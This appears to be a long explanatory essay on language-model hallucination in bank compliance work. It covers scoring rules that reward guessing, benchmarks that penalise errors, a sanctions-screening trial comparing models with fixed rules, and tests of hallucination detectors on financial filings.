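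Models may also get rule numbers wrong because neural networks store such details poorly. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though published works are mentioned so often in other texts that few should be facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles and that a database built from the same text would be more reliable. The same is probably true of section numbers in a long rulebook full of similar clauses. A plain index would have shown that the flower-shop bank's policy has no section 9.3.

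### How scoring rewards a guess

After the first stage, developers train models further, partly to reduce such errors. They then choose between versions by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 70% sure gains 0.7 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, and it would still gain by answering if it were only 5% sure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its instructions could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

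Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made almost four times as many errors.

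The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for the model that is 70% sure.

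| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2.00 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues also propose an open rubric, in which the question itself states the penalty. They want the well-known benchmarks to adopt this practice because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

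### What the experiment found

The *Nature* version tests a simple way of reducing hallucinations in four models. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. The table shows results on SimpleQA when the question did not mention scoring. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the agreement check | Net score | Net score with the agreement check |
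|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models but improved their net scores. A developer who chooses between versions by accuracy would reject the check.

When the question did state the scoring, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. A compliance team that writes "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" into its instructions shouldn't assume that the answers it gets are 90% reliable. A later section covers whether any measure of a model's confidence can be trusted for this purpose.

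The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, which supports the claim about incentives better than the claim about causes. Neither version of the paper directly tests whether scoring makes models guess, which would require training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Blaming leaderboards is also convenient for a leading developer, since it decides for itself what to reward in training.

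Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead attribute confident errors, among other failures, to training and scoring each answer separately. They propose that developers reward models for answers that are consistent with each other. A model that reads section 4 one way for one customer and the opposite way for the next would lose points even if nobody had supplied the correct reading. An error penalty alone would not detect this conflict without an answer key. But rewarding consistency would do nothing about the consistent errors described earlier.

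### Setting the threshold from a firm's own costs

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to set penalties by real-world harm, because the harm depends on the task and the user. A bank knows its task, so it can try. In alert handling, abstaining means referring the alert to a person. Let R be the cost of a referral and M the cost of wrongly clearing a true case. If the model is right with probability p when it clears an alert, clearing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. That is less than R only when p is greater than 1 − R/M, so

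t = 1 − R/M

Suppose a referral costs €50 in investigator time. The confidence threshold t is then 0.9 for answering a question about a rule, if a wrong answer costs about €500 to correct, and 0.9995 for clearing a sanctions alert, if a miss costs €100,000.

The second figure is more attainable than it sounds because true matches are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts, 100 of them about listed people, the system clears 94,907 and is wrong about two, so 99.998% of its clearances are correct. But easy cases dominate that average, and the rule applies to each alert. When a customer has a common name and no birth date on file, the firm needs a probability it can believe for that particular customer.

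The same rarity can make the formula give an absurd result. Every alert in that queue is 99.9% likely to be false before anyone looks at it, so if the bank priced a miss at less than 1,000 referrals (€50,000 here), under the formula it should clear the whole queue unread. No supervisor would accept that, and a bank isn't allowed to treat a sanctions breach as a cost it can choose to bear. The calculation is still useful for setting a minimum and for showing staff how much they are assuming when they call an error rate acceptable.

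The published scoring rule also needs changing for this kind of work because it penalizes every wrong answer equally. Escalating an innocent customer wastes €50, while clearing a listed one may cost €100,000. The threshold should therefore apply only to clearing, and the model should escalate by default when its confidence falls short. For a drafted report, abstaining can be much cheaper. The flower-shop draft could have stated that the file gives no founding date for the receiving company, and someone could then have looked it up.

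### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

A separate, broader argument often appears alongside this one. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that any language model used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate.

The proof is a version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It uses a numbered list of models, including every stage of their training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about something. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every question after it, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

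This relies on some strong assumptions. Each question must have exactly one correct answer, which a computer could in principle work out, and the model must learn only from examples of questions with their answers. The truth can also be any computable function, including one constructed to contradict the models, although sanctions lists are not written for that purpose.

The theorem also gives no error rate, because it doesn't depend on how often each question comes up. Suppose the first question on the list makes up half of all use, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but a user would meet one about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that good enough training data and a suitable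 algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even though the infinite set of errors remains. They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. Their result doesn't give an error rate for any existing model either.

Kalai and colleagues give a simpler counterexample: a program that answers only from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers cannot hallucinate, but maintain that one that answers any unseen question will be wrong under some possible set of correct answers. They also state that their theorem does not apply when the model receives outside knowledge, for example from a database. Most compliance systems receive such knowledge, so the theorem does not cover them.

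Perhaps the theorem's most important limitation, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't cover errors on problems well within a model's abilities. Comparing two dates of birth is such a problem, so computability doesn't explain why a model in Huyut's test cleared listed people against its own findings. Xu and colleagues recommend against letting a language model make safety-critical decisions automatically without guardrails, a knowledge base or human control. This advice is sensible, but a bank could reach the same conclusion without the theorem.

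### What declining to answer leaves unsolved

Giving a model evidence changes what it needs to remember, but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that their scoring argument holds for any model, including one with a search tool. When the search fails to find the answer, a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing. For example, a compliance model may retrieve four passages about customer checks when the exemption is in a fifth.

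A model that often abstains can also create a lot of work for staff and still make many errors. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the SimpleQA questions, but 57% of the answers it did give were wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini. If a firm gave it 1,000 questions that hard, staff would have to research 632 of them, and the model would answer 208 incorrectly and 160 correctly. A bank therefore needs to know both the share of questions a model answers and the share of those answers that are wrong.

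Its abstentions didn't mean that GPT-5-mini knew less. When the instructions told both models to guess freely, it scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The best-known test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, launched in November 2025. Its factual questions cover fields including law, business and health. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100. The equal reward and penalty correspond to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

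Scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. In a spring 2026 edition of the results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. After its release, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 44. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

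Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines, or only partly answers, about 9%. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. With a nine-point penalty for each error, the same set of answers would score about −29, well below the zero for refusing everything, though a model told about the penalty might abstain more. Claude Fable 5.2 has far more knowledge than its predecessors, but it would still answer too often for work that calls for 90% confidence.

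Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get right. A model that knows very little can therefore have an excellent rate if it declines almost every question. On the earlier version of the test, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 has the lowest on the current version, at 4%. This is evidence that a frontier model can decline when it doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't mean that 4% of Gemini 4's answers are false. All these questions test memory, without a rulebook or a customer file, so none of the scores is an error rate for compliance work.

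Developers' own figures need similar care. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but the company changed the figure the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version and test run. Variation of that size could bring a rate near 4% close to zero or roughly double it.

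Scoring practice has changed somewhat since the 2025 paper. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with that model, as a source for the net score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis replaced three accuracy tests in its main index, including MMLU-Pro, and added others, including AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the firm Harvey now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

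Many prominent tests still treat a non-answer as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell to 56%, from 93% when another model answered the refused questions. Its rank dropped from second to 94th. The refusals came from Anthropic's safety restrictions, not from uncertainty. But a model that declined the same questions because it was unsure would have lost just as many points, so a developer who wanted a higher rank would still do better to let it guess.

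## The view that fixed rules should decide whatever rules can decide

Under the first two views, the model still makes the decision, and people either check its output afterwards or change what developers reward. People who hold a third view want ordinary code to make every decision it can, leaving the model only the rest, such as whether two spellings belong to one name. A few lines of code can check whether two birth dates differ, whether a payment exceeds €5,000 or whether a column of deposits adds up, and they give the same correct answer every time.

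### A policy in the prompt and a policy in code

Many systems instead paste the bank's policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply it. When a bank changes a threshold, a program applies the new one on its next run, but a model may not. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 fields of regulation and platform policy, each with its governing rule, and asked whether the case complied. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or changed every "must" to "must not". Deleting the rule changed about 5% of the verdicts, swapping it changed 8%, and reversing it changed 7%. Four of the models were right at least 90% of the time with the real rule, and their accuracy without it was within four percentage points of their accuracy with it.

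As Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, easy cases explain much of this, because the description of a case often reveals the verdict. The models were also fairly small or old. But a bank that tightens its policy can't infer from a good accuracy score that its model will follow the new wording.

### The sanctions trial

The best public evidence for the third view is a trial by Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank. Huyut took 7,103 entries for individuals from the UK and EU sanctions lists and built 12,200 synthetic customers to screen against them. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, whose names appeared in six forms, including exact names, Turkish spellings of Arabic or Cyrillic names, changed word order and typing errors. Half had a birth date that matched the list, and the other half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month or a year off by one.

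Some of the 11,000 innocent customers were namesakes of listed people, with birth dates at least five years from every listed date. Others shared a listed person's birth date but had a different, similar-looking family name. The rest were a general population.

Under the 291-word written policy, small date discrepancies are not conflicts, and variants in spelling or word order count as the same name. Three rules and three openly available models processed the same alerts. One rule escalated everything, and one escalated only exact date matches. The third, the policy rule, cleared an alert if the dates conflicted under the policy and escalated the rest, without assessing the name. The models returned assessments of the name and the date, a decision and a reason. The table gives the results, calculated as Huyut had planned.

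| Method | Listed persons wrongly cleared | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 135.5 |
| Exact date match | 49.1% | 24.4 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 0.6 |

Code can apply a rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong. The exact-match rule, for example, missed half of the listed persons because it did not allow for the small discrepancies that the policy tolerates.

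The policy rule escalated 298 innocent customers, and gemma-4-31b escalated only seven. The difference comes from customers who share a birth date with a listed person but have a different family name. A date check alone can't clear them, because that requires judging that the names differ. On these figures, a bank would probably choose gemma-4-31b and drop the rule.

### A safety test that passed for the wrong reason

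Huyut had sealed the hypotheses and tests before any model processed the study data. The safety test compared each model's miss rate with the policy rule's. A model passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate minus the rule's was below 2 percentage points. The upper ends were 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7, so all three models passed.

But the policy rule should not have missed anybody. It cleared an alert only when the birth dates conflicted, and Huyut had not meant to give any listed person a conflicting date. A bug in the program that generated the customers caused the misses. To create some of the small discrepancies, the program changed one digit of the day. If the result was zero or above 28, it set the day to 18, so a listed person born on the 30th could become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. The bug affected 21 customers, 20 of whom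 triggered an alert in the basic name search.

The policy required clearing all 20 cases. The policy rule did so, but two of the models escalated all 20 and the third escalated 19. The bug had raised the rule's miss rate to about the same level as the models' miss rates.

Without these customers, the rule missed none of the 1,097 remaining listed persons with alerts, and the models missed 17, 21 and 24. The upper ends of the intervals rose to 2.5, 2.9 and 3.2, so every model failed the test. The lower ends were all above zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Huyut published both analyses, but made the correction after seeing the results and did not rerun the models on repaired data. The pilot had included two customers like those removed, but nobody investigated the rule's unexpected misses there. Huyut now recommends tracing the cause of any such miss before starting the main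 run.

The rule's perfect score also follows from how Huyut built the test. Once the faulty cases are removed, every listed person has a correct or nearly correct birth date. In practice, a sanctioned person can open an account with forged documents, or the sanctions list can contain the wrong birth year. A date rule would clear that person every time. The 20 faulty cases resemble this situation, and the models escalated nearly all of them. Those escalations broke the policy, and 20 is a small number, but the corrected result doesn't show that a date check is safe when a date is false.

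### Three ways to clear the wrong person

Each model had its own typical fault. The table sorts the misses in the corrected analysis by what the model had written about the listed person.

| The model's own assessment | deepseek-v4.1-flash | qwen3.8-flash-next | gemma-4-31b | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dates conflict | 18 | 6 | 6 | Hallucination |
| The name is different | 3 | 1 | 11 | Mostly judgement |
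| Neither, but cleared anyway | 0 | 17 | 0 | Wrong decision |
| Total | 21 | 24 | 17 | |

In the first row, the model had both dates and a policy stating that small discrepancies don't count as conflicts. Its answer of "conflict" contradicted the supplied source, so it was an intrinsic hallucination under the broad definition. It probably wasn't a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, at least for deepseek-v4.1-flash, because that model seems to make this mistake systematically: all but one of its misses involved a small date discrepancy. Some people would prefer to call it a misapplied rule. Whatever the error is called, code would have avoided it. The models assessed the date correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, which is good for a language model but poor for a task that only requires comparing two dates.

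The second row is harder to classify. The model gemma-4-31b typically erred by treating word-order and typing variants as different names. Calling the same words in another order "different" contradicts the policy as plainly as a false date conflict does. But deciding whether one changed letter is a typing error or another family's name takes judgement, and a reasonable analyst could get it wrong.

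The third row contains no hallucination for a detector to flag, because the stated assessments required escalation and only the decision was wrong. One possible cause is training that rewards only the final answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of models that read images, points out that such training gives a model the same reward whether or not its reasons support its answer. Nobody has tested whether this explains the behaviour of qwen3.8-flash-next.

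A decision that contradicts the model's own assessments is also the easiest of the three faults to catch. Huyut's models filled in separate fields for name, date and decision, so a program can compare the fields and escalate any alert where they disagree. This would have reduced qwen3.8-flash-next's misses from 24 to seven. It would add little work, since even the least consistent model followed its own assessments in 98.6% of alerts. Checking free-form reasons is less reliable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), for example, used a second model to judge whether each written explanation supported its verdict.

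### Dividing the work

Huyut proposes a hybrid. Code would determine whether the dates conflict, and the model would judge only the name. The system could clear an alert on the name alone only if the model was confident and the customer's name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one. Huyut also recommends the consistency check, and wants human reviewers to sample the alerts that the model cleared, since those are where a listed person could slip through. (This bears on the EU's coming requirement of human intervention, which a later section covers.)

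Huyut did not test the hybrid, but the table above allows a rough guess at its miss rate. If code decided the dates and a consistency check were run on the decisions, only the misses in the second row would remain (three, one and 11 of the 1,097 listed persons). But a model that wrongly saw a date conflict may have misjudged the name as well, and a model that gets only the names may judge them differently. The safeguards still need a working measure of confidence and a definition of a near-transliteration, and writing that definition is close to answering the question the model was meant to answer.

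Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, tested another way to divide the work, based on the difficulty of each comparison. Their system first looks for an exact match, then calculates an ordinary similarity score from 0 to 100. It records scores below 45 as non-matches and scores above 98 as matches, and sends only the pairs in between to a language model. This took 45% less time than sending everything to the model and was just as accurate. The test covered organisation names and street addresses, but not personal names or birth dates, and Allen and Hatfield chose the two cut-offs using the same test data. The test shows that simple matching can handle the easy comparisons, but the hard ones, which would probably include disguised names, still depend on the model.

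Another experiment, from the Spanish bank Santander, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 300 synthetic banking cases with five possible outcomes, from approval to refusal (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*). In one version, the model received the policy as text. In the other, fixed gates decided the clear cases instead of the model. For instance, they refused cases with a very high risk score and a sanctions flag, and deferred cases with a nearly empty file. Accuracy rose from 42% in the first version to 91% in the second.

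That is a large gain, but the gates can't account for all of it. They decided 33% of the cases, so even if the model had got all of those wrong before, at least 16 of the 49 points must have come from elsewhere. The second version also made the model generate several candidate decisions and rewrite thin arguments, which may have helped. A bigger problem is that rules with similar thresholds had set the "correct" answers, which gives the gates an advantage.

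The gates also didn't improve the model's own explanations. About 41% of the deferrals it still wrote gave a human reviewer too little to act on, compared with 27% when it worked alone (from a small number of deferrals). A gate that tests for a flag also has no effect if the flag is missing from the file. When de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González removed information from the case files, accuracy with gates fell to 39%, not far above the 33% without them.

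### Copying a number

The same division applies to written explanations. In the Singaporean bank OCBC's system for detecting money mules, a trained classifier decides which accounts to flag, and the language model only explains the result. The model receives the ten factors that most influenced the classifier's score, each with its exact value and contribution. Its instructions forbid it to cite anything else.

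Even so, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that the most common faults in all three models tested were exaggerated contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread ratios of money coming in to money going out. The models averaged 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 for factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The test covered only 20 alerts, but that is enough to show that a model given the right number can still report it wrongly.

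OCBC responded with stricter instructions and periodic human review. A template would be simpler for the numbers. The model would leave a gap in the sentence, and a program would fill it with the figure from the record. The triage system of Torres and colleagues instead lets the model write the amounts and checks them afterwards.

A template can't prevent a correct figure from being misinterpreted. One of OCBC's published explanations describes "the entity" as having existed for over 32 years and suggests somebody may be exploiting established accounts. The 32 years may well be the customer's age, because the classifier's most influential factor is the number of days since birth.

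### The reply that rules are brittle

OCBC's experience also supplies an argument against fixed rules. The classifier replaced a set of thresholds, each of which looked at one feature of an account. Analysts had confirmed 61% of the alerts from the old rules as money mules. They confirmed 89% of the classifier's alerts, and the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. Mules who learn to stay below each threshold can still have an unusual combination of features. (What beat the rules here was a statistical classifier, so the result is no argument for letting a language model decide.)

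Rules fail most visibly on names. The fuzzy matching in Huyut's trial, which scores how many characters and words two names share, found every exact name but only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. The other 31% account for most of the listed persons who triggered no alert, and they far outnumber those whom any of the models wrongly cleared. Adding a search based on embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that related names lie close together, raised the 69% to 74%. The policy rule then reversed some of that gain by clearing alerts with low fuzzy scores, including correct ones that only the new search had found. The models escalated some of these people but cleared others whom the rule would have escalated, and in the corrected analysis they had no overall advantage.

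*Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), from the UK's sanctions office, OFSI, describes a miss of this kind. A person under Russia sanctions opened an account at part of Bank of Scotland with a British passport. The passport omitted the middle name and differed from the sanctions list by a few letters, all common variations when Russian names are written in English. The automatic screen raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. It paid a penalty of £160,000. The bank could have caught the match without a language model, because the variant spelling was already in a commercial list that the banking group used to identify politically connected customers, but not for sanctions screening.

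The largest public comparison of the two approaches comes from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and similar records into one database. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, each labelled to show whether both records describe the same person, company or other item. The paper compared language models with the matcher OpenSanctions had been using, a fixed formula that combines 18 measures such as name similarity and agreement between dates. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

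| System | F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

The language models score much higher on F1 than the old formula. But the formula has a lower miss rate than all three of these models, and miss rate matters most in sanctions screening. It misses less because OpenSanctions had set it to catch every plausible match and leave the rest to analysts, which also produces a huge number of false matches. F1 scores are high for everything in this test because 77% of the pairs are true matches, and a program that always answered "same" would score 87%. In a bank's queue, almost every alert is false, so the difference between 62% and 4% would determine how many analysts the bank needs.

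The individual errors are more informative than the averages. Two men on Pakistan's list of banned persons share a name, and the formula gave them a match score of 0.98 although their national identity numbers differ. A stricter rule about identity numbers would have separated them. In another case, from OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), ordinary matching gave a score of 0.97 to two records of substitute councillors, one in Schlins and one in Schruns. A language model correctly kept them apart because these are different Austrian villages, and it would be impractical to write a rule for every pair of villages with similar names.

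The models also make characteristic mistakes. Smith and colleagues found that they matched names across scripts poorly and treated dates that were off by one as proof of a different person. In Huyut's trial, deepseek-v4.1-flash made the same date error. OpenSanctions has also seen model answers that questioned whether a defence minister could later become prime minister. It now uses ordinary matching to find candidate pairs, has two models assess each pair separately, and sends disagreements to a person.

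Brittleness is a good reason not to let string matching make the final decision on names, but it is a much weaker reason to let a language model compare dates. People who favour fixed rules can therefore accept the limits of string matching on names and still argue that rules should compare dates.

### Who sorts the questions

Somebody still has to decide which questions code should answer. For example, a rule might require disclosure of material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can calculate the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgement. A program that only looks for the word "conflict" will approve disclosures that nobody has assessed.

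Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found that language models, which a bank might use for this sorting, do it badly. Four models, all well behind the current frontier, labelled 832 conditions according to whether a fixed check could settle them. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, but at least one model disagreed with the others on 52% of the conditions in guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and on 65% of those in the EU's AI Act.

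On the 73 rule conditions of a working credit agent, the models tended to mistake conditions that needed judgement for ones that code could settle. GPT-4o made this mistake on 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. Even when all four models agreed that a fixed check would be enough, they were wrong 17% of the time. One rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. Code could look up the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the lookup would not confirm that the customer had consented.

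Only 24 of the credit agent's conditions needed judgement, so the percentages are imprecise. Rhodes, who works for a company in this field, concludes that the boundary needs to be settled in advance. A compliance officer and a programmer could do that by hand for a 291-word sanctions policy, but it would be much harder for Abu Dhabi's 640,000 words of rules. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which presents a system for turning regulations into executable code, notes that automatic translation into formal rules still often introduces mistakes.

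Even a single sentence in a policy, such as section 4 of the flower-shop bank's, may need to be split into a part that fixed rules can decide and a part they can't. Code can establish that the deposits are just below the threshold, but not why the customer chose those amounts.

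## Whether hallucination scores on financial documents measure the right thing

People on every side of this dispute quote hallucination rates, many of which come from tests on company filings. Filings are convenient because they are public and full of numbers that anyone can look up. Before a bank relies on such a rate, it needs to know what the test counted as a hallucination and whether a model could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

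### Restoring a missing number

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that generate text. It removes one number from a sentence in an S&P 500 company's annual report and asks the model to restore it. The model sees the report's tables, the text introducing them, the sentences before and after the gap, and a hint about whether the answer is a percentage or an amount. If the sentence is "Revenue increased by ___ in 2024" and the table gives revenue of $400 million followed by $440 million, the answer is 10%. A wrong number counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the table.

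In a pilot, financial experts sorted 300 such numbers by the work needed to find them. Of these, 212 could each be read from a single table cell, 58 required comparing one item across periods or categories, 22 required combining two items, and eight required several steps or at least three items. The best models of the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had high overall accuracy but got 10% to 20% of the multi-step calculations wrong. Small open models scored close to zero on the hardest type. Those models are now more than a year old, so their error rates are out of date. But because about seven in ten of the numbers were simple lookups, a high overall score is still weak evidence that a model can calculate.

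FAITH tests models only on numbers that a reader could work out from the supplied material. In the pilot, the experts judged that 824 of 1,124 numbers could not be worked out this way. Excluding such numbers makes the scoring fair, but it also removes the cases in which a model should decline to answer.

The marking also rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them, so $1.23 billion matches $1,230 million and €5,000 matches €4,950. This rounding hardly matters in an annual report, but it would remove the gap that makes the flower-shop owner's deposits suspicious.

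### Telling true answers from false ones

PHANTOM (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests hallucination detectors, which judge whether a source supports an answer. Its questions concern documents that companies and funds file with the US securities regulator, the SEC. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful answer and a hallucinated one to each question, and experts checked some of them. Ji and colleagues also placed the relevant passage within up to 30,000 tokens of other filing text, and detection got worse as the text got longer. Half of the answers are hallucinated by design, so a PHANTOM score measures how well a detector works and can't show how often any model hallucinates in use.

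Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared answer lengths in 15,443 of these pairs without running a detector. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A quarter of the faithful answers had at most two words, while the shortest hallucinated answer had 28. From their figures, a rule that flags every answer longer than 55 words, without checking the filings, would catch about three-quarters of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about a quarter of the faithful answers, so it would be right roughly 75% of the time.

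Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model on this kind of data made it a much better detector. Some of that improvement could come from learning that long answers tend to be false, though Chen and colleagues don't show that any detector relies on length. A detector that did would be a nuisance in a bank, where a proper account of a suspicious customer can run to several pages.

Copied wording is another clue that an answer is faithful. Chen and colleagues measured the share of three-word sequences in each answer that also appear in the source. The median was 0.55 for faithful answers and 0.34 for hallucinated ones. Many faithful answers are close to quotations, but others are loose paraphrases that share less wording with the source than most hallucinations do. A detector that relied on shared wording would reject those paraphrases and accept a clause copied word for word from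 the wrong chapter of a rulebook.

As Chen and colleagues describe them, two tests from 2026 close some of these gaps. K-FinHallu (Cho and colleagues) creates false answers by minimally editing Korean conversations about finance, such as by changing a number or a qualifier, so an answer's length should reveal little about whether it is false. Unlike FAITH, it also includes questions that can't be answered from the supplied passages. Even strong detectors struggled to identify the kind of error.

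FinReflectKG-HalluBench (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali) gives detectors passages from annual reports and a knowledge graph, which is a set of short factual statements such as "company A – owns – company B". When Kumar and colleagues added noisy statements, most detectors got worse. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for those no better than chance, fell by as much as 84%. Language-model judges tended to rely more on the structured statements than on the text. This is worrying for compliance because a customer database consists of structured statements, and some of them are out of date.

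### One accuracy figure, nine kinds of error

In PHANTOM, 81% of the hallucinations misrepresent the source, so its score reveals little about rarer kinds of error. Chen and colleagues therefore took 454 of its questions and generated nine kinds of false answer to each. A verification pass confirmed 3,654 of the 4,086 answers as hallucinations. They then ran a detector built on an unnamed language model, which classified 80.2% of the answers correctly, but its miss rate varied widely across the nine kinds.

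| Kind of error | Confirmed cases | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Written in PHANTOM's original style | 301 | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Wrong person, company or other entity | 357 | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 441 | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 400 | 6.8% |
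| Invented regulatory requirement | 452 | 5.3% |

Hallucinations made up 89% of this test, so a program that flagged every answer without reading it would have scored 89%, which is higher than the 80.2% score.

The detector was better at spotting one altered figure in an otherwise correct answer than at rejecting an answer that differed greatly from the correct one. The length of the source made no difference, unlike in Ji and colleagues' tests. Perhaps a changed digit is easier to detect because it creates a single, definite point of conflict, which a loosely argued answer lacks.

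Invented regulatory requirements had the lowest reported miss rate, but another table in the same paper implies that the detector missed about 10% of them. That table gives its accuracy on the category as 89.7%, and nearly every attempt in the category produced a real hallucination. The setting probably also made detection easier, because an invented legal duty stands out in an answer about a company's finances. It would stand out less in an answer about a rulebook, where nearly every sentence states a duty.

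Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions so that it decides whether an answer is hallucinated before naming the kind of error. Accuracy rose to 95.6%, and to 99.3% for invented regulatory requirements. But the new instructions have the detector compare each answer with the question, the source and the correct answer. A bank's detector would not have the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also tested the new instructions on the examples whose errors had prompted the rewrite, and they recommend a further test on new examples.

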